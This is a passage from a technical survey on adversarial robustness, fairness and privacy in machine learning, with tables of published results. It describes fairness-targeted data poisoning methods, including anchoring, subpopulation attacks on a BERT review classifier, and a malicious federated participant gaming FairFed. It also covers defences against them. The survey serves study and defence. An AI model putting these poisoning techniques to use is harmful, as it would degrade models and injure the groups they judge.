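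| Threshold | Easy class, clean error | Hard class, clean error | Average clean error | Average error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.34 (ordinary training) | 4.8% | 12.1% | 8.5% | 15.1% |
| −0.08 (adversarial training) | 2.8% | 14.9% | 8.8% | 14.6% |

The average error under attack falls by half a point, but the hard class's error rises even under attack, from 17.9% to 21.5%. Xu and colleagues proved that the same shift happens with any number of inputs, provided the two classes differ in spread and the attack budget is too small to move one class's centre onto the other's.

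The example shows that adversarial training can widen the gap between classes without lowering average accuracy much. It doesn't fully describe CIFAR-10, where clean error rose for cars too. The gap there probably comes from both a general loss of accuracy and a shift that hurts the harder classes.

### Similar classes

Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness*, argued instead that a class is weak when another class in the dataset looks like it. Cats and dogs were the two weakest classes in their CIFAR-10 experiments, and the network mistook each for the other about equally often. On CIFAR-100, it often confused different kinds of people but almost never confused people with reptiles.

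They also found that the gap exists without adversarial training, and that adversarial training widens it. An ordinary network's accuracy on its worst class was about 9 points below its average, compared with about 30 points for an adversarially trained one. Changing the type of network or the training settings hardly altered which classes were weak, so the cause seems to lie in the data. The gap appeared both in networks trained mainly on robust features and in those trained mainly on non-robust ones.

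In *DAFA*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested this explanation. They trained one robust classifier on cats and four other kinds of animal, and another on the same cat photographs and four kinds of vehicle. Cats were the hardest of the five classes to classify among animals and the easiest among vehicles, so their difficulty can't depend on the cat photographs alone.

Across the ten CIFAR-10 classes, robust accuracy was higher for classes that were further from the others on average, and showed no relationship with how spread out a class was. This is weaker evidence than the cat experiment because Lee and colleagues measured the distances inside a trained network, and a network that confuses two classes will tend to place them close together.

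The two explanations are compatible. In the threshold example, moving the centre of the hard class from 2 to 4 would reduce the gap in clean error after adversarial training from 12 points to 3, with the spreads unchanged. With three or more classes, a gap can arise even when the spreads are equal. If three equally wide classes lie in a row, the middle one has errors on both sides and the outer ones on only one.

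### An audit of published models

Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026), in *GF-Score*, scored each class in 17 robust CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench to check whether the same classes are weak in other people's models. Cats were the weakest class in 13 networks and dogs in the other four. Cars were the strongest in ten. The networks came from many different training methods, which again suggests that the pattern comes from the data.

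Shah and colleagues also concluded that more robust models have larger gaps between classes. Their detailed results support this for the difference between the strongest and weakest class, but look different on other measures. The table averages those results for the five networks with the highest robust accuracy and the five with the lowest. The Gini coefficient measures relative inequality and is 0 when all classes have the same score.

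| | Five most robust | Five least robust |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest class minus weakest class | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| Score of the weakest class | 0.24 | 0.08 |

The more robust networks have less relative inequality, and their weakest classes are better protected. The scores are rough because they are based on a network's confidence in the true label rather than on attacks. Two networks with almost the same robust accuracy, 73.7% and 72.9%, have overall scores of 0.105 and 0.488. The audit is therefore better evidence about which classes are weak within a network than about which networks are fairer.

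Two of the five networks that Shah and colleagues tested scored zero for at least one ImageNet class. An average score can hide a class with almost no protection, which would matter greatly if that class were "pedestrian".

### Giving weak classes more weight

The simplest remedy is to give more weight to errors on low-accuracy classes during training. After each pass through the data, Benz and colleagues raised the weight of every class with below-average accuracy and lowered the others. In an adversarially trained network, this reduced the worst class's shortfall in clean accuracy from about 30 points to about 10, while average clean accuracy fell from 78.9% to 75%.

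Average accuracy fell more under attack, from 48.8% to 40.2%, while robust accuracy on cats rose by only about 7 points. Much of the improvement in fairness came from lower accuracy on the stronger classes.

Xu and colleagues found that giving more weight to attacks that flip correct predictions on deer made the network resist those attacks better but misclassify more unmodified deer. They therefore also gave weak classes a larger perturbation budget during training, up to 16/255. The combined method, Fair Robust Learning, raised robust accuracy on the weakest class from 17.3% to 30.5% and reduced average clean accuracy from 84.5% to 83.0%. Average robust accuracy also rose, but they measured it only with projected gradient descent.

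Sun, Xu and colleagues (2022) objected in *Improving Robust Fairness via Balance Adversarial Training* that Fair Robust Learning helps weak classes by hurting strong ones. Their alternative adjusts the attack to each training image and stops it near the point where the network first makes a mistake. It also discourages the network from favouring particular wrong labels.

Lee and colleagues proposed DAFA, which moves weight from the easier class in each pair to the harder one, in proportion to how readily the network confuses them. The cat class gets a lot of weight from the dog class and hardly any from the car class. The same weights also set each class's perturbation budget.

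The table shows their comparison of the remedies on CIFAR-10, which used a stronger attack than most of the original papers did. Each remedy starts from TRADES. Worst-class training focuses on whichever class is doing worst, and class-wise calibration adjusts the budget and other settings for each class.

| Method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Robust accuracy, weakest class |
|---|---|---|---|
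| TRADES alone | 82.0% | 49.8% | 21.3% |
| Fair Robust Learning | 83.0% | 44.7% | 25.8% |
| Balance Adversarial Training | 87.2% | 45.9% | 17.8% |
| Worst-class training | 81.0% | 46.3% | 28.6% |
| Class-wise calibration | 79.8% | 50.8% | 27.6% |
| DAFA | 81.6% | 49.1% | 30.5% |

Balance Adversarial Training had the best clean accuracy but left the weakest class less robust than it was without a remedy. DAFA did best for that class and lowered the average only slightly, though its own developers ran the comparison.

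Zhi, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness*, derived the weights from an explicit objective:

loss = average class loss + √(η × variance of the class losses)

where each class loss is the average loss on attacked images of that class, and η sets how much inequality costs. If two classes have losses of 1 and 2 and η is 0.5, minimising this has the same effect as giving the harder class 85% of the weight. As the losses become more equal, the penalty shrinks. An earlier method, which *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025) attributes to Ma and others, also penalises variation between classes.

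On CIFAR-10, Zhi and colleagues' method raised the weakest class's accuracy under AutoAttack from 18.8% to 32.3%. Average robust accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point, and average clean accuracy fell from 83.8% to 80.6%.

None of these remedies has done much for the weakest classes of CIFAR-100. In tests by Zhi and colleagues, the worst class's accuracy under AutoAttack was 1% with ordinary adversarial training and 2% with their method, a difference of one image because each class has 100 test images.

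### Classes are not social groups

A class is a label that the model predicts, while a social group is a set of people who share an attribute such as race or sex. The lender's two classes are "will repay" and "will default", and each contains people from both group A and group B. A model could be equally robust for the two classes and still be much easier to fool about members of group B. Evidence about classes such as cats and cars therefore doesn't show that adversarial training harms any group of people.

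Nanda, Dooley and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness Through Robustness*, say a model has robustness bias if one group's examples lie much closer to the decision boundary than other people's. Clean accuracy doesn't measure this. In their illustration, two classifiers are both 100% accurate, but an attacker can flip 70% of one group's predictions and 30% of the other's with the first classifier, and 30% of each group's with the second.

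Nanda and colleagues measured how far photographs lay from the decision boundary in networks that predict a person's age group, a task they describe as flawed in itself. In UTKFace, a collection of photographs labelled by age, gender and race, those labelled "Black" tended to be less robust than others in every network tested, and those labelled "Asian" tended to be more robust. Results for some age groups varied between networks. Nanda and colleagues conclude that robustness bias depends on both the data and the model. Networks pretrained on ImageNet had some of the bias after a single pass through the face data, and it could persist through the rest of training.

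The distances for deep networks are only estimates. For a simple linear model, where exact distances are available, estimates from attacks matched them on which side was more robust 83% of the time, and estimates from randomized smoothing did so 67% of the time. More importantly, all the models had ordinary training, so the study shows that groups can differ in robustness but not that adversarial training increases the difference.

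Measures that make a model fairer can also make it easier to fool. *Fairness Increases Adversarial Vulnerability* (2022) found that fairness constraints moved test examples closer to the decision boundary, and that attacks flipped up to 9% more predictions as a result.

### Robust training on income data

Some attacked inputs both cause an error and widen the gap between groups, for example when an attacker gets a creditworthy member of the disadvantaged group refused credit. *To be Robust and to be Fair* (2023) argues from this overlap that adversarial training, which trains a model to stay accurate under attack, should also limit how far an attack can widen the gap.

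In *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, Rivas and Frank (2026) tested adversarial training on 45,222 records from Adult, an old census dataset, to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. They compared men and women, the only two sex categories in the data, and did not let the models use sex as an input. Their attacker tries to cause errors, not disparity, and can change six numeric fields, including age and weekly working hours, by up to 0.3 standard deviations each.

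The table gives averages over three training runs. The parity gap is the rate of positive predictions for men minus the rate for women, in percentage points. The opportunity gap is the same difference among people who actually earn more than $50,000. Balanced accuracy is the average of a model's accuracy on high earners and its accuracy on everyone else.

| Model and training | Parity gap, clean | Parity gap, attacked | Opportunity gap, clean | Balanced accuracy, attacked |
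|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, ordinary | 18.95 | 23.85 | 12.21 | 64.12% |
| Logistic regression, adversarial | 18.48 | 19.18 | 17.32 | 71.88% |
| Logistic regression, adversarial with fairness budget | 9.13 | 9.17 | −2.97 | 67.30% |
| Small network, ordinary | 18.64 | 24.22 | 7.99 | 62.75% |
| Small network, adversarial | 18.30 | 18.89 | 8.74 | 74.20% |
| Small network, adversarial with fairness budget | 10.04 | 9.59 | −8.70 | 71.09% |

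The attack widened the parity gap of the ordinary models by about 5 points. Adversarial training removed 85.7% of that increase for logistic regression and 89.5% for the network, but left the original gap of nearly 19 points almost unchanged. This training makes the model's decisions more stable, whether or not they were fair.

The results were less favourable for the opportunity gap, which adversarial training widened on average for both models, by 5 points for logistic regression and by less than 1 for the network. The gap varied by 4 to 5 points between runs, so three runs are weak evidence of an increase. However, Rivas and Frank cite a 2021 study by Sooksatra and Rivas in which adversarial training on the same dataset worsened a measure based on equalized odds.

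These results come from two small models and a limited attack. The attacker does not change categories such as occupation, and the attack used in training was weaker than its stated budget. It took ten steps of 0.01 from the original record, so it could move a field by at most 0.1 standard deviations, a third of what the test attack allowed. The results are weak evidence of how large networks would behave, or of what an attacker who can change more fields could do.

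### When closing one gap opens another

The fairness budget in the table limits the difference between men's and women's average predicted probabilities during adversarial training. If the squared difference exceeds a chosen value τ, the training loss goes up. The table uses τ = 0.015, which allows a difference of up to about 12 percentage points.

This cut the parity gap under attack roughly in half compared with adversarial training alone. Both models lost some balanced accuracy but still scored higher than the ordinarily trained models. But the opportunity gap changed sign, so high-earning women became more likely than high-earning men to get a positive prediction. At the tightest setting, τ = 0.005, the parity gap under attack shrank to 0.25 points for logistic regression and 2.91 for the network, while the opportunity gap reached −19.87 and −22.50. Logistic regression's balanced accuracy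 fell to 59%, below that of ordinary training.

A reversal like this is easy to produce when one group has more high earners. For each group,

positive rate = share of high earners × true-positive rate + share of others × false-positive rate

Suppose 30% of men and 10% of women are high earners, and the model flags 60% of high earners and 5% of everyone else in both groups. Its opportunity gap is zero, but it flags 21.5% of all men and 10.5% of all women. Closing the difference in flagging rates only by flagging fewer high-earning men would lower their true-positive rate from 60% to 23% and change the opportunity gap to −37 points.

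The models in the experiment did something similar. With τ = 0.015, logistic regression's rate of positive predictions on clean records fell by 8.4 points for men and rose by 0.9 points for women. The network's rate fell by 6.4 points for men and rose by 1.8 points for women. Most of the improvement in parity therefore came from giving men fewer positive predictions.

The opportunity gap reversed at different points in different runs, and in 6 of 24 comparisons it didn't reverse at all. Rivas and Frank didn't try the fairness budget with ordinary training, so their experiment can't show whether adversarial training contributed to the reversal. The arithmetic doesn't require an attacker, so the same reversal could happen to a lender who enforced demographic parity on an unattacked model.

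## How attackers make a model unfair

The evasion attack that Rivas and Frank tested widened the gap between men and women only as a side effect of causing errors. A poisoner can widen the gap deliberately, and the attack may barely show in the model's average accuracy.

### Why small groups need less poison

Suppose the lender has 10,000 training records, of which 500 come from group B. An attacker who flips 50 labels changes 0.5% of the training set. But if all 50 belong to group B, the attacker has changed 10% of that group's labels. If all 50 belong to the 250 members of group B who repaid, the attacker has mislabeled one in five of the group's repayers.

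Group B's small size also hides most of the damage in the average. If group B makes up 5% of cases and its accuracy falls from 90% to 60% while everyone else's stays at 90%, overall accuracy falls only to 88.5%. The lender would have to measure accuracy for each group separately to notice.

### Aiming at a fairness measure

In *Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness*, Solans, Biggio and Castillo (2020) adapted the two-level poisoning problem to this goal. They started from the ratio between the two groups' rates of favourable predictions, which should be at least 0.8 under the four-fifths rule of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. The loan model that approved 32% of group B and 50% of group A has a ratio of 0.64, so it would fail.

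The ratio is hard to optimise because it jumps whenever a prediction flips, so Solans and colleagues use a smoother objective. They label everyone in the disadvantaged group favourable and everyone in the advantaged group unfavourable, then search for poison that maximises the model's loss on those labels. A model that gets these labels wrong refuses the disadvantaged group and approves the advantaged one.

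They tested the attack on COMPAS, a dataset of 6,167 offenders in Florida used to predict who will be rearrested within two years. The poison caused more wrongly unfavourable predictions for the disadvantaged group and more wrongly favourable ones for the advantaged group, but had a smaller effect on accuracy. An ordinary poisoning attack, aimed at lowering accuracy, affected fairness much less. The attack also worked when the attacker had only a substitute for the victim's model. Once the poisoned share passed about 20%, however, accuracy dropped so much that the victim could easily notice. Poison computed for logistic regression transferred well to support vector machines and less well to decision trees and random forests.

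The anchoring attack in *Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks* (Mehrabi, Naveed and colleagues, 2020) is simpler and needs no gradients. The attacker picks a real person and adds closely similar records from the same group, but with the opposite label. For example, the attacker adds women with bad credit near a woman with good credit, and men with good credit near a man with bad credit. The decision boundary then shifts against women and in favour of men. The attack can do more damage if many other people's records resemble the chosen person's, because the poisoned records affect them too.

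Mehrabi and colleagues also built a gradient-based attack that maximises the covariance between a person's group and their distance from the decision boundary. They compared the attacks on COMPAS, German Credit (a set of credit profiles) and a survey of drug use, with gender as the protected attribute. The covariance attack widened the gaps most. Anchoring, which is meant for attackers who want to leave accuracy mostly intact, also usually widened them more than the method of Solans and colleagues did.

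These attacks used a lot of poisoned data. The tests included cases with one poisoned record for every ten clean ones and cases with equal numbers of each. They show that an attacker can target fairness, but not that a small share of poisoned data is enough to do it.

### Poisoning one group at a time

Much smaller attacks can work if the attacker targets a narrow group. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) assumes an attacker who can only add records and doesn't know the victim's training data or weights, but has similar data. The attacker chooses a group, copies some of its members from that similar data, and gives all the copies the same wrong label.

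The attacker can define the group by known attributes, such as race and age, or let an algorithm find clusters of records that a neural network represents in similar ways. Clusters are usually easier to attack because the model already treats their members alike. The table shows results for the five clusters in each dataset that the attack harmed most, when the attacker used about as many poisons as the cluster had members. The last two columns give the rise in error rate in percentage points.

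| Data | Average number of poisons | Share of training set | Target cluster | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 181 | 0.7% | 61.6 | 1.3 |
| Faces (UTKFace) | 38 | 0.5% | 38.5 | 2.9 |
| Film reviews | 136 | 1.1% | 12.9 | 0.5 |

These are the worst cases, and many other clusters were harder to attack. The film-review model was BERT, an early language model, and doubling the poison raised the average damage on that model to 30.3 points. But the clusters were groups of similar reviews, so the result doesn't show whether an attacker could make a language model treat named groups of people differently.

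The attack also lowered accuracy for groups defined by attributes. On the Adult income data, with two poisoned examples for each member of the target group, accuracy for Black women who had finished high school fell from 91.4% to 76.7%. In a model that predicted gender from photographs, accuracy for one age band of people labelled Latino or Middle Eastern fell from 100% to 60%. That model's inputs were only pixels, so removing race from a model's inputs doesn't prevent this kind of attack. The exact figures are uncertain because some of these groups are small.

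Defences gave uneven protection. TRIM, which repeatedly discards the records with the highest loss, removed all of the 48-point damage to one cluster of faces but increased the damage to another from 24 to 26 points. In one test, spectral signatures, the defence of Tran and colleagues, found 45% of the poison, but the damage to the target rose from 22 to 29 points. Another defence found all the poison but deleted a quarter of the training data, and the damage fell only to 19 points.

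Jagielski and colleagues also proved that some learners can't resist such attacks. The proof applies to learners that decide each group's label using only that group's records, as a nearest-neighbour classifier roughly does. If the attacker adds as many mislabelled records as the group has genuine ones, nothing in the data shows which half is real. When 10,000 records are divided into 20 groups, the smallest group has at most 500, so 500 mislabelled records are enough to attack it. Neural networks don't follow the proof's assumption exactly, and no group in the experiments fell to 0% accuracy, even with twice as many mislabelled records as genuine ones. The proof also doesn't cover a defender who checks the model against trusted, carefully labelled records from each group.

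### Flipping the labels of one sex

A medical experiment suggests another defence, which is to stop the model from telling the groups apart. In *Towards Fair Medical AI*, Zheng, Jacobs and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict lung cancer from the CT scans of 10,299 patients and tested it on 2,199 others. A pretrained network turned each scan into 1,408 numbers, and a simple classifier could predict the patient's sex from those numbers with 99.4% accuracy.

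The researchers flipped 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the cancer labels for one sex and left the other sex's labels unchanged. The equal-opportunity gap rose from 0.035 to nearly 1 as they flipped more labels. A gap of 1 means the model finds every cancer in one sex and none in the other.

They then trained a second network to rewrite the 1,408 numbers so that a classifier could no longer easily infer sex or age. Accuracy at inferring sex fell to 64.7%, and the gap stayed at or below 0.046 no matter how many of the men's labels they flipped. Without poisoning, cancer predictions were as accurate as before.

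The poisoning test measured only the gap between men and women, so a small gap doesn't show that the method prevented harm. A model that missed every cancer in both sexes would have a gap of zero. If a model can't distinguish men from women, false labels for men should mislead it about women as well, so the method may spread the harm instead of preventing it.

### When a fairness constraint helps the attacker

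A lender might try to protect group B by requiring equal error rates during training. *On Adversarial Bias and the Robustness of Fair Machine Learning* (Chang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) found that this requirement can make a model easier to poison.

Suppose the loan model approves 80% of the people who would repay in each group, which is 3,800 of 4,750 in group A and 200 of 250 in group B. An attacker adds 50 records of unusual group B members who repaid, all of whom the model refuses. These 50 records out of 10,000 may have little effect on a model trained without a fairness constraint, but they lower group B's measured approval rate among repayers to 200 of 300, or 67%. If the model can't learn to approve the new records, it can still satisfy equal opportunity by lowering group A's rate to 67%, which means refusing 633 more people who would repay.

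Chang and colleagues tested this on COMPAS, using equalized odds as the constraint and race as the protected attribute. In the weaker version of their attack, the attacker could only choose which genuine records to add, without altering any record or label. The most effective attack put most of its poison in the smallest subgroup, Black defendants with the less common label. The table shows the equalized-odds gap on clean test data when the attacker added one record for every ten clean ones.

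| Poison | No constraint | Gap of at most 0.1 in training | Gap of at most 0.01 in training | No gap in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Random records | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Chosen records | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| Chosen records and labels | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.55 |

The constraint made the model fairer when there was no attack, but under attack the models with the strictest constraints were the least fair. They satisfied the constraint on the poisoned training data but not on real defendants. Their accuracy also dropped more, and most of the extra loss was among the white majority. With twice as much poison, the constrained models were barely more accurate than always predicting the more common label.

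The setting favoured the attacker because the researchers removed hard-to-classify people from the training and test data but left them in the pool the attacker chose from. Adding hard cases at random had little effect, though, so the attack depended on careful selection.

### What theory says about learning fairly from bad data

A better algorithm can't always avoid the problem. In *Fairness-Aware PAC Learning from Corrupted Data*, Konstantinov and Lampert (2021) studied an attacker who can replace a randomly chosen share α of the training records with anything. They proved that for some data, no learning algorithm is guaranteed to get close to the best combination of accuracy and fairness. This holds even with unlimited records, because the attacker still controls the same share of them.

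The extra unfairness that the learner cannot avoid is inversely proportional to the size of the rarer group, so the worst case is ten times worse when that group makes up 5% of the data than when it makes up half. The attacker can also sometimes force the learner to return a model that is as accurate as possible but very unfair. A lender who checks only accuracy would not notice the unfairness.

A formula from Blum, Okoroafor and colleagues (2023), in *On the Vulnerability of Fairness Constrained Learning to Malicious Noise*, shows how group size enters. If a group makes up a share r of the population, the attacker can change the rate at which any fixed model appears to approve that group by at most

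α / ((1 − α) × r + α)

With α = 0.5%, this is 9.1 percentage points for a group with r = 5%, and 0.5 points for the other 95%. A perfectly fair model can therefore appear to miss demographic parity by almost 10 points.

Konstantinov and Lampert's proof applies to learners that must pick one model from a fixed list. If an attack makes the best model on the list look unfair, the learner may have to switch to a very different one. Blum and colleagues let the learner adjust a model by randomising some of its decisions. With probability p, the model's answer is replaced by a random one, which approves the applicant with probability q.

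This means demographic parity can be restored by changing few decisions. Correcting an apparent shortfall of 9.1 points for group B means changing about 9% of the decisions in a group that makes up 5% of applicants, or less than 0.5% of all decisions. Blum and colleagues proved that the loss of accuracy is at most proportional to α, which is the best possible even without a fairness requirement.

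For equal opportunity, the loss can be proportional to √α, which is about 7% when α is 0.5% (ignoring constants). Suppose a model approves everyone who would repay, and the attacker plants group B repayers whom the model refuses. The lender can equalise the rates by approving all of group B, which lowers accuracy in proportion to r, or by refusing a share of about α/r of the good applicants in group A. The attack does most damage when the two losses are similar, which happens when r is about √α. For equalized odds, in some cases randomising doesn't help and the loss stays large however small α is.

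These results are milder than the earlier ones, but they concern accuracy. The adjusted model satisfies the fairness requirement on the poisoned data, which is all the lender can see, but by the formula above, the groups' true approval rates could still differ by up to about 9.7 points. Randomising can also give two identical applicants different answers, which a lender might find hard to defend.

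### Attacks on shared training

In federated learning, an attacker can send a biased model update directly instead of poisoning records. *Fairis* (Trivedi, Kaaniche and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 attack by Kasyap and colleagues in which one malicious participant raised the demographic parity gap by up to 90%. The attacker's model can stay accurate, so a server that rejects inaccurate updates won't catch the attack.

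Some servers try to reduce bias by giving less weight to certain participants. Under FairFed, a 2023 rule, each participant reports its model's fairness gap, and the server lowers the weight of those furthest from the average. An attacker can exploit this by training its model to have exactly the average gap. On the one dataset where Trivedi and colleagues got this to work, however, the attacker's weight rose only from 34.2% to 34.9%, and it introduced about four fifths less bias than it otherwise could have. The honest participants' models there were almost perfectly fair, so the attacker had to make its own model fair to match their average.

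Fairis, the remedy they proposed in August 2026, uses each participant's own equal-opportunity gap F, which runs from 0 to 1, and ignores the average:

weight = (η − F) / (sum of η − F over all participants)

The constant η is slightly above 1, so no participant's weight reaches zero. If three lenders report gaps of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.8 and η is 1.01, their weights are 47%, 42% and 11%. The server also caps the size of each update, because otherwise the third lender could make up for its low weight by sending a larger update.

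The researchers tested Fairis with three participants, one of them malicious. Equal weighting would give the attacker 33.3% of the total weight. The table shows the attacker's weight under Fairis and how far its accuracy differed from that of an honest participant with the same data.

| Data | Attack strength | Attacker's weight | Difference in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwanese credit card customers | 0.5 | 19.8% | 0.5 points |
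| Taiwanese credit card customers | 1 | 15.2% | 3.8 points |
| Taiwanese credit card customers | 2 | 4.8% | 11.1 points |
| Adult income | 0.5 | 33.5% | 18.3 points |
| Adult income | 1 | 33.6% | 23.8 points |
| Adult income | 2 | 18.3% | 20.1 points |

On the Taiwanese data, Fairis reduced the weight of an attacker that accuracy checks would almost certainly have missed. On Adult, it gave the two weaker attackers slightly more than an equal share of the weight, because the honest participants' models were even less fair than the attackers' models.

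Giving the attacker less weight also didn't reliably make the other participants' models fairer. Their fairness gaps stayed between 0.41 and 0.54 on the Taiwanese data under every rule tested, and Fairis gave them no advantage on Adult.

The rule also relies on participants to report their gaps honestly. If the third lender in the example reported 0 instead of 0.8, its weight would rise from 11% to 37%. Trivedi and colleagues assume this doesn't happen and are working on ways to verify the reports.

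Honest reports can also mislead. Suppose one lender's model approves all of its good applicants, 99 from group A and one from group B. Another lender's model rejects all of its good applicants, one from group A and 99 from group B. Each lender reports no gap between the groups' approval rates for good applicants. Across both lenders, however, 99% of good applicants in group A get a loan, compared with 1% in group B.

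## What happens when defences are combined

The lender would want a model that resists attacks, protects its applicants' records and treats groups A and B alike. No single defence does all of this, so the lender would need several, and each can weaken the others. The conflict between privacy and fairness is one example.

### Why private training costs small groups more

Bagdasaryan and colleagues found in 2019 that training with differential privacy widens accuracy gaps between large and small groups, and that a lower ε makes this worse. Cresswell (2025), in *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Intersectionality*, names uneven clipping as the main cause. A model is usually less accurate for a group with few records, so those records have larger gradients. In ordinary training, the larger gradients give the group extra influence, which helps the model correct its mistakes, but clipping removes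 most of that influence.

Suppose a batch contains 95 applicants from group A, whose gradients each have a norm of 0.8, and five from group B, whose gradients each have a norm of 4. If the gradients within each group point the same way, group A's add up to 76 and group B's to 20, which is 21% of the combined total. Clipping each gradient to a norm of at most 1 leaves group A's sum at 76 but reduces group B's to 5, or 6% of the new total.

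Noise makes the problem worse. With the σ of 1.55 from the earlier example, the noise in any one direction is typically about 2% of group A's total but 31% of group B's.

### Why members of small groups are easier to identify

Small groups also have more need of privacy protection. Suleymanov, Novruzova and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs*, explain this by estimating how much a model's score for a record changes if training leaves that record out:

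change in score ≈ (1/n) × s · H⁻¹ · g

Here n is the number of training records, g is the gradient of the loss on this record, s is the gradient of its score, and H is the curvature of the loss, averaged over all records. Now suppose that the weights that matter for one group depend only on that group's m records. Those records supply a share m/n of the average curvature, so inverting H brings in a factor of n/m. The n cancels, leaving

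change in score ≈ (1/m) × s · K⁻¹ · g

where K is the average curvature within the group. Other things being equal, a record in a group of 100 changes its own score ten times as much as a record in a group of 1,000. Membership inference relies on this change. Real models share weights between groups, so the formula is only a rough guide.

Suleymanov and colleagues tested the prediction on six real datasets and a synthetic one. They divided people into four subgroups by demographic group and true label, then ran three membership inference attacks on each subgroup. The smallest subgroups were consistently the easiest to identify, and fairness methods didn't remove this disadvantage.

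Differential privacy made most attacks little better than guessing, but it greatly reduced accuracy for some subgroups. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for random forests trained without a fairness method.

| Data | Disadvantaged group, unfavourable label | Advantaged group, unfavourable label | Disadvantaged group, favourable label | Advantaged group, favourable label |
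|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | −25.5 | −0.8 | +2.0 | +1.6 |
| Medical survey | +2.3 | +5.2 | −25.4 | −33.1 |
| Bank marketing | +4.1 | +1.6 | −39.7 | −35.0 |
| COMPAS | +12.8 | +13.9 | −29.9 | −36.7 |

In the synthetic data, only the smallest subgroup, with about 50 of 2,500 records, lost accuracy. It was also the only one that the attack could still identify noticeably better than by guessing. In the real data, the losses depended on the label. The private models became much less accurate for people with the favourable label in both demographic groups and more accurate for everyone else, evidently because they predicted the unfavourable label more often. Suleymanov and colleagues describe the subgroups that lost accuracy as privileged, but by their own definitions one of the two belongs to the disadvantaged group.

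Gradient clipping can't explain these losses, because random forests don't train on gradients. The researchers report a similar pattern for neural networks trained with clipping and noise.

Standard fairness measures often improved under differential privacy, mainly because the model got worse for everyone.

### Whether fairer models leak more

Chang and Shokri argued in 2021 that fairness constraints can increase leakage for the group they are meant to help. Suppose the loan model's training data includes 50 people from group B who repaid their loans, and the model approves 60% of them, compared with 80% of the repayers in group A. To close the gap without refusing more of group A, it must approve ten more of group B's repayers. If no general pattern separates those ten from defaulters, the model has to memorise them individually, which makes them easier to identify.

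Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Fairness Interventions Come at the Cost of Privacy*, found the opposite on average. They trained neural networks to recognise smiles in photographs where one gender outnumbered the other nine to one. A fairness method that trains on blended examples cut the accuracy of a simple membership inference attack from 59.8% to 53.2%. Under the reference-model attack, the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 0.1% fell from 0.6% to 0.2%. Clean accuracy rose from 87.6% to 90.5%, so better generalisation may explain some of the improvement in privacy.

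These findings conflict less than they seem to. Chang and Shokri worked mainly with decision trees, which can easily isolate individual records. Tian and colleagues reported average leakage. Their method lowered the network's confidence on the majority's training photographs and raised it on the minority's, so the average could fall even if the minority became easier to identify.

The audit by Suleymanov and colleagues measured subgroups separately and found that the effect of fairness methods on leakage varied with the method and the model. A method that enforces fairness constraints during training reduced leakage the most in random forests but did poorly in decision trees and neural networks. Reweighing, which gives more weight to under-represented combinations of group and label, reduced leakage slightly in the simpler models. Adjusting the finished model's predictions brought the success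 rate of attacks close to that of guessing but shifted errors between subgroups unpredictably. Across all the fairness methods, overall accuracy changed by at most about 3%, but accuracy for a single subgroup changed by up to 33%.

The audit therefore supports Chang and Shokri's warning for some models, but not as a general rule. Its results for neural networks were mixed, which gives less reason for optimism about them than the results of Tian and colleagues.

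Making a deployed model fairer can also put privacy at risk. Tian and colleagues showed that an attacker can infer membership more accurately by comparing answers from the old and new versions, because the update changes the model's confidence differently for training records than for records it wasn't trained on. An attacker could save the old answers before an update, or even report a bias to prompt one.

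### A common cause for side effects

Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023), in *SoK*, attribute side effects like these to overfitting and memorisation. Their framework appeared at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2024. Overfitting is the gap between a model's accuracy on training data and on new data. Memorisation concerns a single record:

memorisation = P(correct if trained on the record) − P(correct if not)

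If models trained on an applicant's record classify her correctly 90% of the time, and models trained without it do so 30% of the time, her record's memorisation is 0.6.

The framework lists factors that affect overfitting and memorisation, including the size of the training set, the number of rare records and the size of the model. To predict a side effect, a user checks how the defence changes each factor, then how that change affects the harm. For example, adversarial training makes training records easier to distinguish from new ones, so the framework correctly predicts more leakage.

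The factors can also conflict. Adversarial training moves the decision boundary away from most training records, which the framework associates with less leakage. If another factor suggests more leakage, the user must judge which matters more, so the framework still depends on expertise.

Duddu and colleagues listed 14 untested combinations of defence and harm, and tested two for which they already had convenient code. Both tests used census data on income.

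The framework's first prediction was that a fairness method would make it harder to reconstruct a person's details from the model's output. With ten attributes per person, the reconstruction error rose from 0.85 to 0.95, but the model's accuracy fell from 84.4% to 78.0%. With 20 or 30 attributes, the fairness method made almost no difference, as the framework also predicted.

The second was that publishing explanations, which show how much each attribute contributed to a prediction, would reveal the make-up of the training data. An attacker used the explanations to guess whether women made up 50% or 10% of the data. With 15 attributes, the attacker was right 65% to 81% of the time, depending on the type of explanation. With 35, the attacker was right 50% to 60% of the time. The researchers compared the attack with random guessing, so this doesn't show that explanations reveal more than the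 predictions alone.

Waheed and colleagues later tested a third combination with Amulet, their software library for measuring side effects across eight kinds of risk. They found that adversarial training had no consistent effect on how well an attacker could infer a person's race or sex. On census data, the attacker's accuracy at inferring race rose only from 58.6% to 60.6%. Results on face photographs varied, and the networks used for them were not very robust, so the question remains open.

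The 2026 model inversion experiments are harder to explain with the framework. Torp and colleagues' network with shuffled labels revealed no faces, even though it had memorised its training data. Smith and colleagues' MixUp network generalised well but revealed most of the faces. The kind of feature a network uses seems to matter more here than how much it memorises. The framework includes a model's preference for stable patterns as a factor, but doesn't list it as affecting reconstruction.

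### Effects of each defence

The table summarises how common defences affect four kinds of harm. Leakage here means membership inference, and unfairness means differences between social groups. Watermarking defends against model theft. The owner trains the model to give unusual answers to certain inputs, and can later recognise a copy by those answers.

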